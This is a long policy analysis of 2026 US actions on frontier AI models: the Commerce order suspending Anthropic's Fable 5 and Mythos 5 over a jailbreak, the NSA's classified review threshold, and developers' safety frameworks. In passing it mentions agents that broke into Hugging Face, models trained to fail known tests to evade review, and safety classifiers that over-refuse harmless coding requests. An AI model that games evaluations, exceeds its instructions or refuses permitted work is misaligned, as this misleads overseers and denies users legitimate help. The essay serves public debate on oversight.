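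Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee in July, he said only that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

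Officials could not have known on June 12 exactly how far the bypass reached. That uncertainty could justify a pause of several days while experts tested it. It is harder to see why the order had no end date, or why Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, had received only verbal evidence of it when the letter arrived.

### A limit that nobody wrote down

Lutnick's letter named two products but gave no level of ability above which a model needs a license. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. He probably stated the legal ground but not the facts behind it, which would explain the difference between the reports.

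An unnamed official came closest to describing a threshold, telling Axios that other models were not security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The official named no test a developer could use to determine whether its model was as capable as Mythos. BIS had also based its 2022 chip limit on an existing product, but any chip designer could calculate whether a new chip crossed it.

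The official's remark also omits the bypass. Fable 5 had the same capabilities on June 12 as on June 9, when the government did not object to its release. Only officials' confidence in its safeguards had changed. Nobody in the government said how serious a safeguard failure has to be before a model must come off the market.

Anthropic focused its objection on this gap. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Narrower jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent them all. It argued that a standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer.

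This follows if any bypass is enough to bring a model under the rule. If the rule covers only models as capable as Mythos, most releases could go ahead for now, but it would cover more of them as competitors caught up. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay shortly before the letter arrived.

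After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four questions:

- How much can the user now do that existing tools, including weaker models, would not allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
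- How easily can other people find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question. The published proposal would give regulators a common measure, but it does not yet set a cutoff at which a developer would have to withdraw a model.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he had used, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

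Without answers to those questions, outsiders could not rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks said the two disputes were unrelated. The warnings from Amazon and other companies could explain the order without any hostility to Anthropic, but there was no written standard that would have let outsiders check that explanation.

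### How the restrictions came off

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he let more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

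The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the main concern was who would use it, since officials could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public. The list of permitted customers also removed the need to check nationality, because Anthropic only had to know whether a customer was on it.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The table combines Anthropic's account with Semafor's.

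| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| June 26 to 30 | Still withdrawn | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | A set of US organizations, with talks under way about adding others |

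Sources differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records the directive as revoked for both models, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that both are back. But National Law Review wrote later in July that Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions, and S&P Global described the reversal as partial. These accounts are mostly compatible, because the formal license requirement ended for both models while Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale, remained available only to selected users. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for its other partners, including foreign ones. A company with no license requirement would not ordinarily need to do that, so the government appears to have kept some influence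 over the customer list by agreement.

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. When it does, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained after the relaunch that the model had become worse.

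CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that officials had considered inadequate on June 12. Strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, so the order was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers' view of both sets suggests that officials settled for closing a known gap rather than demanding a model that nobody could jailbreak.

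Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, although the model had needed no approval when it first went on sale.

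### What allied governments feared

Export controls usually treat allies better than adversaries, but the June order made no exception for any country. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, but British users lost access to it along with everyone else. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model before the shutdown.

President Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that infrastructure someone else controls can be unplugged. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending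 on decisions in Washington.

American officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That gave them some reason to look closely at Anthropic's foreign customers, but it does not explain why a French hospital should lose access to Fable 5.

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defense and that Washington has shown it can revoke that access within days. Very few countries can afford to train such models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries that can't negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbors and keep open-weight models in reserve, since nobody can switch off a copy on a country's own servers.

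The best open-weight models are Chinese and still weaker at this kind of work. In July the British institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. But the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards. Fable 5 refuses many security requests, so a foreign business that switches from it may lose less than these figures imply.

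### Was using the model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. To apply them to Fable 5, the government also had to treat a model as "technology" and a user's access to it as an export, and each of these steps is open to dispute.

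Commerce had apparently never used the interim control power before. The House members pointed out that the same part of the act calls for an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments. That leaves open whether the models had to go through the process for emerging technologies. When BIS put imagery software under a temporary 0Y521 classification in 2020, it needed the agreement of Defense and State and published a technical definition.

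The military intelligence rule applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. BIS normally investigates suspicious buyers to address the risk that, for example, a Chinese agency could use a front company in a third country. That risk is a reason to look beyond China's borders, but it applies to almost any product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that "is informed" letters usually restrict dealings with particular counterparties, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown also criticizes the worldwide reach, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to a finding of military intelligence risk.

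The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The definition mentions "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone sold AI models. Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest part of a model to treat as technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign staff and hardly any customers. He suggests that some individual answers might also qualify, if they contained information needed to build controlled tools for cyberattacks. That theory fits the government's worry better, but it would not justify blocking a foreigner from getting help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items they helped to make.

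The hardest step is treating remote use as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

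The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on the released model's replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also requires so many queries that it would be a better reason to limit heavy users than to cut everyone off.

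Sanctions law, which Treasury already uses to bar some cloud services to Russia, may not be a better fit, because it protects the free flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible on June 15, before the letter was public. The letter showed that Lutnick had used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict access for every foreign person, which makes the order harder to defend.

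### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No reported ruling resolved the legal questions. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules took four years to produce an appeals ruling, so an order that lasts 18 days will likely end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

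Congress has not settled the question either, since the Remote Access Security Act had not become law by November. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked power over remote access in June. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing law means, but BIS's support for it suggests that the agency had doubts too. The November rule on rented computing power left the question open because it requires licenses for chips, not for using a model.

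BIS has not given up the claim it made in June. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers who do not follow the voluntary review process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

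## How does the US government choose which models to review, and should the threshold be secret?

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which takes a gentler approach to models that are good at hacking. It invites developers to let the government examine such models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests and a classified threshold. The White House finished the rules for these reviews by August and has kept them secret too, although the order doesn't require that. Critics point out that older export controls published their limits. That comparison is a good argument for publishing the review rules but a weaker one for publishing the threshold, because a hacking score, unlike the length of an encryption key, depends on how someone runs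 the test.

### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets that level after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order doesn't specify a test, score or amount of training compute, so a model could be covered even if its training took little compute.

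The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as news reports often describe it. The order doesn't specify how long partners should have the model before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a two-day review would satisfy the order.

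Section 3, which contains these provisions, also states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot rely on the section to require a license, but another clause preserves their powers under other laws. This is why Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also gives developers no right they could enforce in court, so a company that disputes its designation would have to sue under another law.

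The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens covered models to the sensors, lasers and avionics controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, because governments want early oversight of all of them. A laser manufacturer can look up the parameters that bring its product under control, but a model developer has to ask the NSA, which both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this system because nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes.

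### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

OpenAI went through a review of this kind before the framework existed. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to initially release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, again a comparison to Anthropic's product.

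OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies on June 26. Accounts differ on who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that, according to OpenAI, it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. That feedback could have been advisory or binding, and none of the three accounts says whether officials rejected any company.

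In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after further government testing and meetings (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

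The length of the review is also unclear. The limited preview lasted 13 days, well under the order's 30-day window. But OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before the preview, so they first saw it about six weeks before the public release. Whether this exceeds the window depends on whether demonstrations and meetings count as access, and on when the 30 days begin.

### The framework that nobody could photograph

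On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official's explanation for withholding the framework: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast ...".

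The next day officials went through the text with a group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. People briefed on the meetings described parts of it to reporters. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, gives these details:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
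- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released.
- During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, rather than a single office.
- Companies should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

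Under the order, the NSA is supposed to measure how good a model is at cyber operations, but two of the reported conditions concern how the developer distributes the model and how it compares with its rivals. A standard based on the state of the art changes with the market, as the tiers for satellite images do. A model could fall outside the standard because a competitor had released something better, even though it could still break into as many computers as before.

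Leaving out open models creates a bigger gap, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no reason to volunteer. That explains why Chinese models are excluded, but it doesn't explain excluding American open models, which developers could submit before publication as easily as OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6.

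The classified threshold may be more precise than these descriptions. But in September a source told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), that the government's definition amounted to telling developers "you know what I mean". Officials had not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so even companies that had read it were relying on memory. Axios also found that the document had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

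*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and there is no public sign that the White House has since released, amended or replaced it. The administration has added other measures. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The accord covers how companies police themselves, so it doesn't settle which models the NSA should review.

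### How voluntary the review is

In July, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance for GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that companies alone decide timing and scope. But two weeks earlier, a source had told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

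The official was formally right. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot make companies hand over their models unless it rests on a power Congress has granted. But Commerce claims a power over foreign access, and the June letters had shown that using it could cut off Americans' access to a model too. Anthropic's models were still offline when officials made their request to OpenAI, and a company weighing a White House request would have known that even if nobody mentioned it.

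Fear of an export order explains only part of the cooperation. OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before the Anthropic order, and both companies had earlier agreed to give government testers access to major models before and after release. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its next flagship, Astra, and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI had placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, so it had its own reasons to want a second opinion. The public knows about that review because Altman mentioned it. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result or disclose that a review took place.

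Critics from different camps nonetheless say the system amounts to licensing. In June, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the administration's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, told Semafor that the secret framework was becoming a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

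The label fits the largest developers best, because they build the models that officials worry about and have the most to lose from an order like Anthropic's. Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might know too little about the system to volunteer. Secrecy can therefore make the system feel compulsory to OpenAI while keeping a smaller developer out of it.

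Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of one part of the process, the NSA's assessment of their models. In practice the agency would need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it can test any model already on sale. It may or may not tell the developer what it finds.

### The case for a secret threshold

The administration has said little about why it wants secrecy, but some arguments for it are straightforward. If developers know the tasks in a test, they can train a model on them, and the score then measures preparation instead of general ability. A developer that wants to avoid review could instead train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its other hacking skills. Publishing tasks built on unpatched flaws in real software would also reveal those flaws to foreign intelligence services.

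Training a model to fail a known test is a worse form of evasion than designing a chip to fall below published limits, because the model may be as dangerous as before. Nvidia's H20, which was designed to fall below the limits, did have much less processing power.

Reed, a columnist at Semafor, offers a different defense. He compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, when the science of safety was decades from maturity, and writes that the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He thinks the framework is mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what new models can do in attack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway.

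The science is immature, which is a good reason to distrust any fixed threshold but a weaker reason to keep one secret. A secret threshold based on poor science is no more accurate than a public one, and fewer people can find its faults. BIS published a limit on computer speed and revised it repeatedly. Publication does have a drawback, though. Congress wrote the old speed measure into law in 1997, and it stayed there after it had stopped being useful, whereas an agency can change a classified threshold quickly.

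Much depends on which part of the system is secret.

| Part of the system | Does the order classify it? | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Yes | That they measure advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Yes, according to Axios | Secondhand descriptions |
| Rules on access, security and choice of partners | No, but the White House withholds them | What people briefed on the meetings told reporters |
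| Which models officials reviewed, and the results | The order sets no duty to publish | What companies or officials choose to disclose |

The risk that developers will train models to the test is a reason to keep the test tasks secret. It is a much weaker reason to keep the threshold secret, because knowing the threshold doesn't reveal the tasks. It is no reason to withhold the rules on how long a review lasts or who counts as a trusted partner. Officials may also share the classified threshold with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best able to game it are also the most likely to learn it.

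Secrecy creates problems for everyone else. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it favors the big companies that previewed the framework, since open-source developers were largely left out. Allied governments don't know whether they can qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A hospital or bank that builds on a covered model can't judge how likely officials are to delay the next version.

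### Can a hacking score work like a key length?

De Mooy gives the fullest case for a public threshold. She accepts that governments may reasonably review dual-use technology before release, and argues that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret assessments. Companies could look up the permitted key length or processor speed while the government's methods stayed classified. She wants AI rules to work the same way. Developers could use a public screen, based on compute or capability, to see whether to expect a review, and the tests themselves would be classified.

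The history supports her more than she claims. The US and Japan tried unpublished terms for supercomputer exports in the 1980s, then replaced them with a published numerical limit in 1991. The US government also accepted for years that publishing a limit revealed something about secret capabilities, since anyone who read the 40-bit limit on encryption could guess that American agencies had trouble breaking longer keys.

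A model's hacking score is difficult to use as a threshold because it depends on the tasks, tools, time limit and number of attempts the tester chooses. By contrast, the length of a 56-bit encryption key is the same no matter who measures it, and an engineer could work out a computer's rating from its design.

Suppose a rule covers any model with a better than even chance of breaking into a simulated company network. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did in July, is well below that threshold if the tester allows a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 52 percent in seven attempts and about 65 percent in ten (1 − 0.9^10). The same model can therefore fall on either side of the threshold depending on how many attempts the tester allows, and a patient attacker can make as many as he likes.

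OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the problem. The models' scores on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI ran the test, which has limits of two and six hours, on an internal service faster than the public one. When it converted the times to public speeds, some runs that had finished within the limit appeared to exceed it. On another set of tests, the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack "under the conditions tested". OpenAI cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

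A developer would therefore learn very little from a score alone, such as 60 percent. A usable public threshold would also have to specify the number of attempts, the amount of computing per attempt, the tools allowed, and whether the safeguards are on. The government could publish all of that and still keep the tasks secret. Developers would then run similar tests to estimate roughly how close their models are to the threshold. The estimate would be less exact than a key length, but the old computer rating was rough too.

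A rough screen is tolerable here because its errors do limited harm. A developer that wrongly concludes its model is covered loses up to 30 days to a review, and one that deliberately scores low on the public screen still risks discovery when the NSA runs its secret tests on the released model. If the same screen decided whether Commerce would forbid foreign access, errors in either direction would do far more harm, and the government would need better evidence than a score the developer had measured itself.

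The agencies have already published a finding without its technical basis. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that American developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) Readers cannot check the judgment, but they know that an assessment took place and what it concluded, which outsiders do not know about most model reviews. In October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published ten recommended practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, which National Law Review's *When the AI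 Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes.

Several proposals would make the process more open without releasing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centers, which already do classified work and take no money from AI developers, check the NSA's standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy would require written reasons, an appeal to another authority and yearly statistics on reviews. She would also let a developer release its model once the review period ended, unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

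The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, includes a similar deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would make NSA review compulsory, extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and give the agency 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Commerce would define covered models by regulation, and because agencies normally publish their regulations, the definition would probably become public even if the tests did not. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

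## Do AI developers hold to their own capability thresholds?

The largest AI developers published their own capability thresholds well before the NSA set a classified one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. The companies write these rules, run the tests and can change both. OpenAI and Anthropic have each loosened their commitments to account for less careful competitors. But in September 2026 OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for cyber risk and restricted access to its hacking abilities. It held back the next version before the end of the month.

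### From a test score to a release decision

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It defines a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It reserves this tracking for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each danger must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with older tools such as those of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

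Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if it removes the bottlenecks that limit them today, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

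OpenAI reaches a decision in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses requests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts, and it weighs everything together, so a score alone doesn't settle the matter.
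3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe how it could cause severe harm and which safeguards would prevent that. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

A High model needs these safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

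OpenAI's committee also has to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "reasonably hardened" target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

Anthropic long relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of security and deployment measures that became mandatory when a model reached a certain capability. It has since reorganized its rules, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 8, centers on a roadmap for safety work and published risk reports, with rules for outside reviewers.

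Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some precautions before a model reaches a critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

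### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to respond to competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it may act only if it:

- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
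- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The actual clause is narrower, since it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards but not abandon them.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles a foreign availability claim in export control. BIS has four tests for such a claim, but OpenAI doesn't say what evidence would confirm one or name any outsider who would check it.

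Suppose a rival's safeguards block 60 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95 percent. The last condition would allow OpenAI to lower its rate to 61 percent. The first might not, especially if OpenAI had more users or a stronger model. But several developers could each decide that their own release adds little to the danger, even though together the releases add a lot.

OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't mention a rival's safeguards. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgment, that silence suggests OpenAI did not use it.

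The same revision removed other limits. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk after accounting for safeguards. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in its work, and instead asked whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. That gives the committee more room for judgment than a named ceiling did. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and relies on usage rules and monitoring to address it.

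Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It dropped its original promise, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic had described the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

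Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, which cites a statement to Business Insider. The argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates what Anthropic commits to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

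Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Defenders of the new version answer that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers did not make similar commitments. Critics reply that most of the earlier text read as an unconditional promise, and that if Anthropic meant "only if others do the same", it could have said so.

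The defenders describe the old text correctly, but the change still matters. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival that was crossing a threshold without proper safeguards. According to Semafor, the lack of a significant lead is now enough, and in a close race that condition holds most of the time.

Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones.

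### Safeguards before proof

The developers have also applied safeguards to models that had not clearly reached a threshold. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High capability in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

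Anthropic had made a similar choice in May. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections, earlier than it had to, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Eight days before the release, however, it had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered.

Staff can give a model a precautionary rating if they can't show it is safe, even if they haven't shown it is dangerous. This suits a field where tests are unreliable, and it does less harm than wrongly releasing a model without protection. Some of the harm from a precautionary rating falls on users, because stricter filters refuse more harmless requests.

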